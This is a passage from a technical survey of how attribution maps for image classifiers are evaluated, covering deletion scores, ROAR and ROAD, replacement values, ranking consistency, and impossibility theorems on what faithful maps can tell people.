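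A random map is a simple way to detect damage, because it contains no information about the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added one to a pixel-flipping comparison of six attribution methods. It concludes that the output falls both because the removed pixels held information and because of an out-of-distribution effect that it calls pixel isolation. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ranked random maps alongside nine real methods and found that pixel flipping gave the random maps a good rank on ResNet50, which faithfulness cannot explain.

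### Retraining after every removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to separate damage from lost evidence by training a new network on the damaged images. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest attributions, with the average colour.
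3. Train a new network of the same design, from random weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network was trained on images with gaps, so gaps alone should not lower its accuracy much. If its accuracy is still poor, the removed pixels must have contained information that the rest of the image lacks. A better attribution method should therefore cause a sharper drop in accuracy.

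Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet and two other datasets, one of birds and one of food. They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels and trained five networks for each condition. They also tested two controls that ignore the model, a random ordering of the pixels and an edge filter.

Three common methods did worse than the random order on every dataset and at every amount of removal. These were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the best and worst of the three differed by only 3.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Without retraining, all three had seemed to work because accuracy fell quickly.

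Averaging noisy maps, as SmoothGrad does, did not help, but two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than the random order. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of their average.

### Whether a retrained model can test the original

If ROAR measures faithfulness, these results count strongly against some of the best-known methods. Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained networks are not the model that produced the maps, but argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the removed pixels were uninformative or other pixels contained the same information. In the second case, they expect accuracy to drop suddenly once the last copy of that information is removed.

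The husky-or-wolf classifier shows why this is not enough. Its maps would correctly mark the snow. But if someone removed the snow from every training photograph, a new network could learn to use the animals' faces. Accuracy would stay high, and ROAR would score the maps poorly even though they were faithful to the original classifier. If accuracy dropped once the faces were removed too, that would show that the photographs contained redundant evidence, but not which part of it the original classifier had used. *GANMEX* (2020) objects more generally that ROAR results reflect how well a method identifies the key features of a dataset more than they reflect any particular model.

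The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining have the same problem. Each example has 16 features, and the model must predict whether a hidden number $z$ is positive:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

Only the first four entries of $a$ differ from zero, so only four features contain information about $z$. The term $\eta$ is noise that all 16 features share, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise in each one. The researchers removed the 12 uninformative features first, an order they regard as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were removed.

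They conclude that the test without retraining was wrong. But the original model relies on those 12 features to cancel the shared noise. A smaller example has two features, $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly. The second feature contains no information about $z$, yet removing it puts all the noise back into the output. A faithful map of this model should therefore give $x_2$ some credit, and the fall without retraining correctly reflects the model's reliance on it.

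ROAR and the deletion score measure different things. ROAR is good evidence that damage to the image can account for most of a fall in accuracy, but much weaker evidence that gradient maps are unfaithful to the models they were computed for.

### How the shape of a gap can reveal the class

Retraining also introduces a new problem, because the network can learn from the pattern of removed pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions this as a weakness of ROAR. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analyzed the effect theoretically and measured it in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

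In their example, a classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map marks the object, so deleting the marked pixels removes it and leaves a gap on the same side. The retrained network can infer the answer from the gap's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good map scores poorly.

In general, let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the altered image. The mutual information $I$ between two variables is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

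$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is the information about the class that the new network can use, which determines its accuracy. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is the information in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask. The third term can offset the second, but it is zero if the mask is visible in the altered image, as when one fixed colour fills every gap.

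Rong and colleagues then trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. With masks from one method, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images.

To remedy this, they make the gaps hard to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. The four direct neighbours each get a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. Their test, which uses this filling and no retraining, is called ROAD (remove and debias).

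The table shows how closely different versions of the test agreed in their rankings of eight attribution methods. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
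| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the order of removal determined which methods looked best. Among four variants of Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version ranked last when the most important pixels were removed first, but best when removal started with the least important. When removed pixels were filled with an average of their neighbours, it ranked best in both orders. Retraining also hardly affected the ranking any more, and skipping it cut the time to score one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

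Rong and colleagues write that the leak affects *RISE* and other evaluations that use a fixed colour. This is less certain for a test without retraining, because their derivation and their experiment with masks both involve a newly trained network, which can learn what a gap in a certain place means. An ordinary classifier has had no such training, although it may still classify a black gap in the outline of a bird as a bird. The second row of the table bears most directly on the deletion score, since only the filling changed and the agreement rose from 0.01 to 0.58.

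### Scattered maps and smooth maps

The texture of an attribution map influences removal tests in its own right, and this connects many of these results. Some methods mark scattered single pixels, while others mark broad, smooth regions.

Retraining gives smooth maps an advantage. Neighbouring pixels are very similar. Rong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours in CIFAR-10. A new network can therefore largely reconstruct scattered missing pixels from their surroundings, but it cannot do this when a whole region is missing. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods appeared to remove entire objects, while the others removed pixels all over the image.

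*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tests this directly. In its ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10, accuracy did not drop for Integrated Gradients and two other methods until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, smooth maps, did slightly better than InputIBA, the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, and when they smoothed InputIBA's maps, it did about as well as Grad-CAM.

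A more recent study, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that both ROAR and ROAD are persistently biased towards blurry maps. Blurring a map adds no information about the model, so a better score after blurring is a reason to suspect that the tests reward the map's texture. It isn't proof of a bias in every case, because blurring might also remove noise from the map.

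Without retraining, scattered maps seem to have the advantage instead. Stassin and colleagues observe that gradient methods, which produce sparse maps of isolated pixels, usually beat all other methods on several faithfulness measures, including pixel flipping. Their random maps also rank well, which fits this explanation, since those maps are as scattered as a map can be. They recommend using such measures only to compare methods that produce similar maps.

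### The replacement value

Removing a pixel means putting something else there, and a small example shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose an image has one white pixel with the value $x_1 = 1$ and one black pixel with the value $x_2 = 0$, and that the class score is

$$0.5\,x_1 + 0.4\,(1 - x_2)$$

The model's class score depends on both a white pixel and a black pixel. If the metric replaces deleted pixels with black, deleting the black pixel changes nothing, so only the white pixel appears to matter. Only the black pixel appears to matter if the replacement value is white.

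Some attribution methods involve the same choice. Integrated Gradients gives the two pixels attributions of 0.5 and 0 when it starts from a black image, and 0 and 0.4 when it starts from a white one. The table shows the deletion scores of both maps.

| Replacement value in the deletion score | Map that started from black | Map that started from white |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.525 | 0.775 |
| White | 0.800 | 0.600 |
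| Mid-grey | 0.663 | 0.688 |

Each map scores better than the other when the deletion score uses that map's replacement value. Both maps are correct, because each describes the effect of changing pixels to its own replacement value, black or white. In a linear model, replacing $x_i$ with $x'_i$ lowers the output by exactly $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which is also the attribution that Integrated Gradients computes from the starting image $x'$. The size of this advantage in real networks is unclear, because the experiments that follow varied the replacement value in the score but not in the attribution methods.

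Tomsett and colleagues compared four attribution methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier by AOPC, the average fall in output as pixels are replaced, starting with the most important. Gradient × Input ranked first when the replacement was the average colour, but SHAP, which approximates a pixel's average contribution over all orders of adding the pixels, ranked first when the replacement colours were random. They point out that replacing every pixel along an edge with one colour changes the edge's contrast but does not remove it, while random colours destroy it more thoroughly.

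Stassin and colleagues used pixel flipping to rank attribution methods on ImageNet, with black, white, random and uniform replacement values. When only the replacement value changed, the agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, was sometimes below 0.2. At a τ of 0.2, about 40 per cent of all pairs of methods swap places. Selectivity, a related test that removes square patches of 14 by 14 pixels, was far more stable, with correlations above 0.85 for every pair of replacement values. Removing patches therefore seems preferable to removing single pixels, at least in this respect.

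Some researchers choose a replacement value that distorts the image less. Englebert and colleagues prefer blur because a flat colour creates sharp artificial edges, though they admit blurred images are still unnatural. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) gives the most thorough comparison. It tests five ways to fill the gaps: the average colour, pieces of other training images, a colour from the same image, a simple extension of the surroundings, and new content from a diffusion model, a neural network that generates realistic images.

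A realistic filling did not settle the matter. The table shows how they ranked three methods in four versions of the test.

| Filling | Removal order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other training images | Most important first | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Other training images | Least important first | LRP | Saliency | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most important first | LRP | Saliency | Integrated Gradients |
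| Diffusion model | Least important first | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Saliency |

Blücher and colleagues measure how much a filling disturbs the model by removing patches in random order and averaging the probability of the original class as they go. This average, which they call the R-OMS score, is also the deletion score of a random map. It is high when the model still recognises the image. Changing the filling shifted the score by 0.188 on average, compared with 0.074 for changing the number of patches, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the patch shape.

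Two ResNet50 networks responded very differently to patches of average colour. One of them, trained with a newer procedure that included many artificial alterations, confidently recognised the right class in heavily covered images. An image that looks unnatural to a person can therefore be quite ordinary for a particular network, which makes the model's influence hard to judge by eye.

Blücher and colleagues attribute the reversals to how much damage the filling does. If it does a lot, the class score collapses even when pixels are removed in random order. A good map then can't do much better than random by removing important pixels first, but it can by removing unimportant ones first. A gentle filling has the opposite effect. They propose scoring maps by the gap between the curves for these two removal orders, which they call symmetric relevance gain, and report that it ranked methods consistently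 across 40 combinations of filling, patches and model. Removing the least important pixels first is equivalent to insertion, so this gap is nearly the same as the insertion score minus the deletion score, provided that both use the same replacement value.

Other researchers prevent the problem from arising. Blücher and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues, among others, in which the model is trained on images with gaps. The maps can then be tested on the same model that produced them, unlike in ROAR, but the extra training takes a lot of computation, and the method cannot be used on a model that has already been trained. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, use artificial images of birds, so they can generate the same picture without a particular body part and have no gap to fill.

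### Whether the score gives consistent results

A measure that gives inconsistent results cannot be measuring one stable property, so Tomsett and colleagues borrowed tests of consistency from psychology. For each image, they ranked the attribution methods by their scores, then checked how well the rankings agreed across images. Strong agreement would not show that the scores measure faithfulness, because they could consistently measure something else.

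They used 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, one classifier, four attribution methods and an edge detector, and removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image. Their measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48. Without the edge detector, which ranked low on most images, it was 0.37, and with random colours as the replacement value it was only 0.13.

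The low agreement means that the method with the best average is often not the best for a particular image. This does not make the averages meaningless, since with 10,000 images they were very precise, even though the scores of single images varied widely.

A more favourable reading is that one method may really be more faithful on some images and another on others, in which case even a perfect measure would rank them differently from image to image. Human judges who rate the same candidate should agree, but each image gives the methods a different task. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of the tests, calls for the same ranking on every image because this makes it easier to choose one method for future tasks. Users may reasonably want this, but a measure of faithfulness need not provide it.

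Tomsett and colleagues also found a more serious problem. When they removed the least important pixels first, the ranking of the methods reversed, and the best scores went to the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a method that assigns only positive attributions. An edge detector never uses the model, so its maps cannot be faithful to the model. It scores well because it gives low values to large areas of uniform colour, and painting these in the average colour removes little information.

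Scores also depended on the class of the image. For example, maps for frogs generally got better scores than others when the most important pixels were removed first, and worse scores when the least important were. This may be because removing pixels pushes a model towards certain classes. Blücher and colleagues cite research by Jain and colleagues in which some ways of filling in removed pixels made a model more likely to predict particular classes, such as "checkerboard". The class score for a real picture of a checkerboard would then stay high as pixels were removed, however faithful the map. Comparing two methods on the same images controls for class, but the result could still change with a different mix of classes.

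Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied a single model and task, so their results show that such measures *can* be unreliable, not that they always are. Stassin and colleagues compared 14 measures using nine attribution methods, two datasets and two kinds of network. Six of the measures concern faithfulness, and the other eight concern robustness, complexity and the effect of randomising the model. They also included three dummy maps: random values, an edge filter and a blob in the centre of the image.

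None of the six faithfulness measures ranked all three dummy maps poorly on every dataset and network, and no two measures agreed significantly across all settings. On VGG16, the average ranks of the real methods were too close to separate the methods clearly. Results may differ for other kinds of image. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined ten measures on remote-sensing images because researchers had developed most of them for ordinary photographs.

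### Searching for the best removal order

Anyone who can compute the deletion score can search for an order of deleting patches that scores well. Trying every order is impossible except on the smallest images, but a greedy search, which picks the best remaining patch at each step, needs at most 19,306 runs of the model for an image of 196 patches.

Greedy search can miss redundant evidence. If either patch A or patch B is enough for a high class score, removing only one of them doesn't change the score, so greedy search doesn't prioritize either patch. A beam search keeps several of the best partial orders at each step. If it keeps an order that starts with A, it can remove B in the next step, and the class score drops sharply.

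*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes the deletion order from a brute-force search as a valid explanation in its own right, related to Occlusion. On this view, an excellent score from a search doesn't discredit the measure. A good argument supports this view. If a low deletion score means that a map is faithful, then the order with the lowest score is the most faithful one, however it was found. Anyone who rejects that order as an explanation has to say what the score fails to measure.

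A search that tries thousands of altered images and keeps those on which the output collapses is especially likely to find images on which the network behaves strangely. For example, the unrestricted searches by Wagner and colleagues could make a classifier output almost any class. A good score is stronger evidence for an attribution method that never used the score, because its maps were not selected for producing such images.

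A searched order shows only which patches lower the class score fastest when a particular filling replaces them. Whether it also explains the original output depends on whether the network treats the altered images much as it treats normal ones. One can check this by scoring the order again with a filling that the search did not use. If the advantage disappears, the search had exploited the filling it used.

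Search also helps to give deletion scores a scale. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* recommends reporting a random order and a searched order next to the methods under comparison. In the earlier example with four patches, a random order scored 0.5 on average and the best order scored 0.275. The map that swapped the two important patches scored 0.325, so it achieved 78 per cent of the possible improvement over the random order.

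### What a difference between two methods can still show

Suppose one method has a deletion score of 0.10 and another has 0.14 on the same model and images. This means that removing the pixels the first method ranks highest lowers the model's output faster, on average and with this replacement value. We can conclude that the first method is also more faithful only to the extent that we can rule out other causes of the gap.

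| Other possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Scattered gaps do more damage | Remove patches, and include random maps with a similar texture |
| The replacement value suits one method | Repeat the test with several replacement values |
| The result depends on the removal order | Also remove the least important parts first |
| A minority of images produces the gap | Report how often each method wins |
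| One method optimised the score | Use a replacement value that it did not optimise for |

A gap in deletion scores that survives these checks is reasonable evidence that one method better identifies the parts of the image the model uses. The evidence is strongest when the two methods produce similar maps, as two variants of Grad-CAM do. It is weakest when a scattered gradient map is compared with a smooth map, because the difference in texture alone could produce the gap.

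Small gaps in deletion score deserve little weight, even if they are statistically precise. For example, RISE's lead of 0.0034 over LIME on VGG16 was measured with only one replacement value for deleted pixels, and a different value can completely reorder the methods. A large, stable gap is more informative, but it still reflects only how the methods rank pixels, averaged over many images.

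## Theoretical limits on what a faithful map can tell a person

Suppose attribution maps are perfectly faithful, so that problems with replacement values and damaged images do not arise. A person studies several maps, along with the images and the model's outputs, and must then predict the output for new images. The person might still fail for several theoretical reasons, though most of the arguments prove less than they first seem to.

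### Where a model looks and what it detects

Suppose two classifiers tell the same two breeds of dog apart, one by the shape of the ears and the other by their colour. In every photograph a person learns from, breed A has pointed, dark ears and breed B has round, light ears. Both classifiers give their predicted breed a class score of 0.9. Covering the ears lowers this score to 0.5, and covering any other part of the image does not change it.

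| Dog | Shape classifier | Colour classifier | Attributions for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed, dark ears | Breed A | Breed A | Ears 0.4, everything else 0 |
| Round, light ears | Breed B | Breed B | Ears 0.4, everything else 0 |
| Pointed, light ears (new) | Breed A | Breed B | Ears 0.4, everything else 0 |

While learning, the person sees the same outputs and the same maps for both classifiers. If the ears fill one of four patches, every map has a deletion score of 0.55, the best that any deletion order can achieve. But the classifiers disagree about the new dog, and the person cannot tell from the maps which rule is in use. The map for the new dog would not help either, since it marks the ears for both classifiers.

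Colin and colleagues suspect this is why attribution maps fail on classes that look alike. They report that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes were more similar.

The argument is correct, but knowing the location still helps. The maps exclude the muzzle, the coat and the background, which leaves far fewer rules to consider. They also help a person choose which photograph to try next. Someone who knows that the ears matter can look for a dog with pointed, light ears, and the model's output for that dog will settle the question.

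A map of single pixels might also separate the two classifiers, because shape depends on the outline of the ears and colour on the area inside it. Grad-CAM's cells are too coarse to show this difference. However, no increase in resolution can separate two properties that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and texture of fur.

Another remedy is to score something other than pixels. *CRAFT* (2022) presents a method that extracts concepts, which are visual patterns the network has learned, and estimates how important each one is. In the example, the shape classifier would get 0.4 for ear shape and 0 for ear colour, and the colour classifier would get the reverse. Fel argues that methods of this kind implicitly use attribution to estimate importance, so the limit seems to come from attributing to pixels rather than from attribution itself. But the ambiguity could return if all the pictures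 illustrating a concept showed pointed, dark ears.

A map can also be faithful to the score for one class without showing what decides between two classes. Suppose visible fur adds 3 to a model's raw scores for both "husky" and "wolf", and visible ears add 1 to the "husky" score only. A faithful map of the husky score gives the fur 3 and the ears 1, but only the ears determine which of the two classes wins. A person trying to predict "husky" or "wolf" would do badly by concentrating on the fur, the brightest part of the map.

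In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?". They find that existing faithfulness metrics mostly test the first kind, and they propose four new metrics that also cover contrasts between classes and broader questions such as "Why dog?". Colin and colleagues asked people to choose between two classes, so their participants needed an answer to the second kind of question.

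### Completeness and understandability

Colin and colleagues also describe a trade-off between an explanation's completeness and its understandability. An explanation is more complete if it contains more of the information needed to predict what the model will do. This meaning is unrelated to the completeness property in Integrated Gradients. Explanations range from an unreadable list of the network's parameters to an oversimplified rule, and Colin and colleagues conclude that the most useful ones should lie in between.

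How much an explanation should include depends on how quickly understanding declines as it grows, so the parameter list does not prove that a partial explanation is best. Suppose an explanation contains a share $p$ of the relevant information, a reader grasps a share $u(p)$ of what it contains, and its usefulness is $p \cdot u(p)$. If $u(p) = 1 - p$, usefulness peaks at $p = 1/2$. If understanding declines more slowly, say $u(p) = 1 - p/4$, usefulness keeps rising until the explanation is complete.

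For a simple model, a complete explanation may be easy to understand. A one-sentence rule about snow or a light background almost fully explains the husky-or-wolf classifier. A trade-off between completeness and understandability is more plausible for a network that separates a thousand classes.

The claim also assumes that an explanation becomes harder to understand as it gains information. This holds only for explanations that already present their information as clearly as possible. A poorly made map can be both unfaithful and hard to read, and a better method could then make it more faithful and easier to read. The trade-off therefore gives no reason to expect that improving a method's deletion score will make its maps harder to understand.

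An attribution map can be too detailed to read and still lack the fact that a person needs, so it is not obvious that these maps contain too much information. A 14-by-14 Grad-CAM map has 196 values, while a map with a score for every pixel of a 224-by-224 image has 50,176, which may be more detail than people can use. Even the larger map may not show whether the model relies on the colour or the texture of the fur.

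### The same ranking in different pictures

The deletion score depends only on a map's ranking, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also sets out formally, but viewers see colours, which can differ between maps with the same ranking. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposes measuring one visible difference, sparsity, which is the rescaled map's highest value divided by its average value. A sparse map highlights a few small areas, which the paper suggests might make it easier to understand.

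The table applies this measure to three maps of the earlier model with four patches, whose class score is $0.1 + 0.5A + 0.3B$.

| Attributions of A, B, C, D | Deletion score | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.275 | 2.5 |
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0.275 | 3.9 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0 | 0.275 | 1.3 |

The sparsest map might be the easiest to read, but it hides the contribution of patch B. Only the map with a sparsity of 2.5 gives the true contributions, and neither the deletion score nor the sparsity identifies it as the best.

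The drawing software's choice of colour scale also affects how a map looks. On a fixed scale, the map with values of 0.31, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28 looks almost uniform. If the software stretches the scale to run from the lowest value to the highest, the same four values are spread evenly across the full range of colours.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, found that the way a map was displayed significantly affected how people judged it. They showed participants Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or masks that reveal only the areas above a threshold, and asked whether each map aligned well with an object in the image. Participants were more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little, and they responded more favourably to maps whose values were nearly all-or-nothing.

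This is good evidence that people respond to more than the ranking. It is weaker evidence about usefulness, because participants judged whether a map matched an object and did not have to predict what a model would do. Researchers could remove the mismatch between score and display by colouring each pixel by its rank. Maps with the same ranking would then look the same, but viewers could no longer see how much each part contributes.

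### The impossibility theorems

The two ear classifiers are one constructed example. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about what a person can infer from attributions. The person wants to know how the output would respond if one feature of a given input changed slightly. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the predicted chance of approval, or a doctor whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the output.

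The main theorem has three important conditions:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, as in Integrated Gradients. If the method uses many replacement inputs, their average output takes the place of $f(x')$.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.
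- **A rich class of models.** The model could be any of a large class, which includes models that behave in a given way near $x$ and follow different straight lines further away. Large enough networks of ReLU units, a standard building block that outputs zero for negative inputs, satisfy this condition.

Another technical condition is that at least some replacement inputs lie outside the neighbourhood of $x$ that interests the person. A black replacement image usually meets this condition.

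Single-input models are enough to show why the theorem holds. Let the actual input be 2 and the replacement value be 0. Completeness requires the attribution to be $f(2) - f(0)$.

| Model | Attribution at 2 | Effect of a small increase in the input |
|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 1 | Output rises |
| $x$ up to 1.5, then $3 - x$ | 1 | Output falls |
| $x$ up to 1, then constant at 1 | 1 | No change |
| $x$ up to 1, then $2 - x$ | 0 | Output falls |

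A feature can therefore have a positive attribution whether the output rises, falls or stays the same, and a feature with zero attribution can still affect the output. Linearity extends this to models with many features, because adding functions of the other features leaves this feature's attribution unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near $x$ and any attribution value, the class contains a model that has both.

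Now suppose the person has to decide from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls. Any decision rule must treat the rising and falling models in the table identically, because both have an attribution of 1. If the rule answers "falls" with probability $t$, it is right with probability $t$ for the falling model and $1 - t$ for the rising one. The two probabilities always add up to 1, as they do for a coin toss. In the paper's notation,

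$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

where each term is the rule's lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with one of the two behaviours.

Each attribution in the table correctly gives the difference between the output at 2 and the output at 0, but the person asked about a small change near 2. Sundararajan and colleagues used the model that becomes constant to criticise the gradient for being zero at 2, yet zero is the right answer to the question that Bilodeau and colleagues consider. Whether a map is faithful can therefore depend on which question about the model it is supposed to answer.

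The deletion score also compares an input with a replacement, so it shares this limit. Removing the feature lowers the output by 1 in each of the first three models, regardless of how the output varies near the actual input. Even the best possible deletion score would not show how the output responds to small changes in the input.

### What the theorems cover and what escapes them

The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Among the six methods that Colin and colleagues tested on people, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity in general. Occlusion is not complete, because when either of two patches is enough for a high class score, covering only one of them doesn't change the score. But Occlusion still fails on the models in the table, since its attributions for them are identical to those of Integrated Gradients, so a method that the theorem doesn't cover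 is not necessarily reliable.

Several ways of learning about a model do escape:

- The plain gradient correctly indicates whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided that the change is small enough.
- If the model is linear, most attribution methods identify its behaviour correctly.
- SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete and linear, so the theorem neither condemns them nor guarantees that they work.
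- Running the model many times on altered inputs answers the question directly.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many model runs the last option would need for a ten-pixel watermark, assuming the output cannot change faster than the input. With about 20,000 runs, this method would detect a model that is sensitive to the watermark more than 90 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm.

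The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee that covers every model in the class, but the networks people train in practice might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also analyse an average case, using the simple models $ax^n - x$ with a random value of $a$. Under their conditions, the sign of the attribution does not match the direction of the model's response between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

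They also ran experiments with networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used fixed rules to infer from the attributions whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

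The results on tabular data are fairly convincing evidence that the problem also occurs outside contrived models. The results on images are less informative about how people use heatmaps, because Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate feature and tested ten pixels per image. A person looking at a heatmap sees regions and rarely needs to know what one pixel does.

The theorem applies to someone who has the attributions for one input, but a participant in a forward simulation study sees several images with their outputs. In the table, the attribution at 2.2 would be 1.1 for the rising model and 0.8 for the falling one, so a second example is enough to tell the models apart. But the outputs alone would also distinguish them, so the extra examples help the person without making the attributions more useful.

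*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions when features work as a group. For example, if a class score rises by 0.8 only when patches A and B are both present, their separate attributions must each be 0 to match the effect of either patch alone, but must add up to 0.8 to match the effect of both. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes attributing importance to groups of features instead. The result of Bilodeau and colleagues requires a rich class of models that the person considers possible. *Sum-of-Parts* describes it as a result about complex functions, but the models in the table need at most two straight lines.

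*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models can rely on different features in the overlapping set, so a ranking that is faithful to one model may be wrong for another. This is a problem for someone who wants a ranking that still holds after the model is retrained, but much less so for someone who studies a single fixed model.

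*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) uses a broader definition, under which an explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models a person considers plausible. By this definition, gradients are not informative if every differentiable function is plausible, and SHAP is not informative if every decision tree is. The result for gradients is compatible with their success on very small changes, because a gradient at one point gives almost no information about the function elsewhere. But if the person already knows that the model is linear, a single gradient reveals all of its weights. The value of an explanation therefore depends heavily on what the person knew or assumed before seeing it.

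### The role of human intuitions

Chen, Feng and colleagues examine these prior assumptions in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022). They reviewed 32 papers that tested people's understanding and found that every test measured understanding of the true label, the model's output or the model's errors. They then asked which of these an explanation can clarify for a person with no intuitions about the task, meaning no knowledge of what determines the right answer.

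One theorem shows that an explanation derived from a model can help a person predict the model's output when they cannot see it, even if they have no intuitions about the task. A second shows that when the output is visible, the explanation cannot improve such a person's judgement of the true label or of whether the model is wrong, because it contains information only about the model and the person has nothing to compare it with.

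Chen and colleagues give the example of an alien who sorts texts by topic without understanding human language. From a map that highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string with the sports category. But the alien cannot know whether basketball is a sport, so it cannot tell whether the model is right. They conclude that faithfulness to the model is not enough to improve decisions about the task.

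People who have intuitions about a task can use an explanation to spot errors, by judging whether the highlighted evidence is relevant and points in the right direction. These judgements can also be wrong. In one dataset of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is evidence that a review is fake, partly because people who invent a review are less likely to give specific details such as a street or neighbourhood. A reader who sees "Chicago" highlighted in a faithful map may dismiss it as a mistake and wrongly overrule the model.

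The theorem about predicting the output is encouraging for attribution maps, but it shows only that an explanation can help someone who uses all its information rationally. With images, even that person needs some general knowledge. They can turn a bright area at the bottom of a photograph into the rule "snow means wolf" only if they recognise the snow. People can also use their expectations to guess what a map doesn't show. Someone who assumes that classifiers rely on shape would predict the shape classifier correctly and the colour classifier wrongly, even though both have the same maps.

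The theorem about errors treats the visible output as only a label, ignoring the probability that most classifiers also compute. An output with a probability of 55 per cent is usually more likely to be wrong than one with 99 per cent. If the interface hides the probability and the map happens to reveal it, the map could help people catch errors even if they know little about the task, though displaying the probability would be simpler.

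Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, who predicted from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw a model's prediction and the feature it supposedly relied on. Some saw the features labelled "A" and "B", which removed most of their intuitions. They agreed with the model 70.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for those who saw the real names.

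Among people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both, agreement with the predictions was 90.7 per cent when the explanations fitted these beliefs and 83.6 per cent when the same predictions came with explanations that violated them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly test their theorems. They made up the predictions and explanations, so no real model produced them and neither kind of explanation was more faithful than the other. The difference in agreement shows that plausibility alone can affect how often people agree with a model.

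### Whether faithfulness is sufficient, necessary or irrelevant

The two ear classifiers prove only that faithfulness is not sufficient for usefulness, because the maps are perfectly faithful and a person still cannot predict the output for the new dog.

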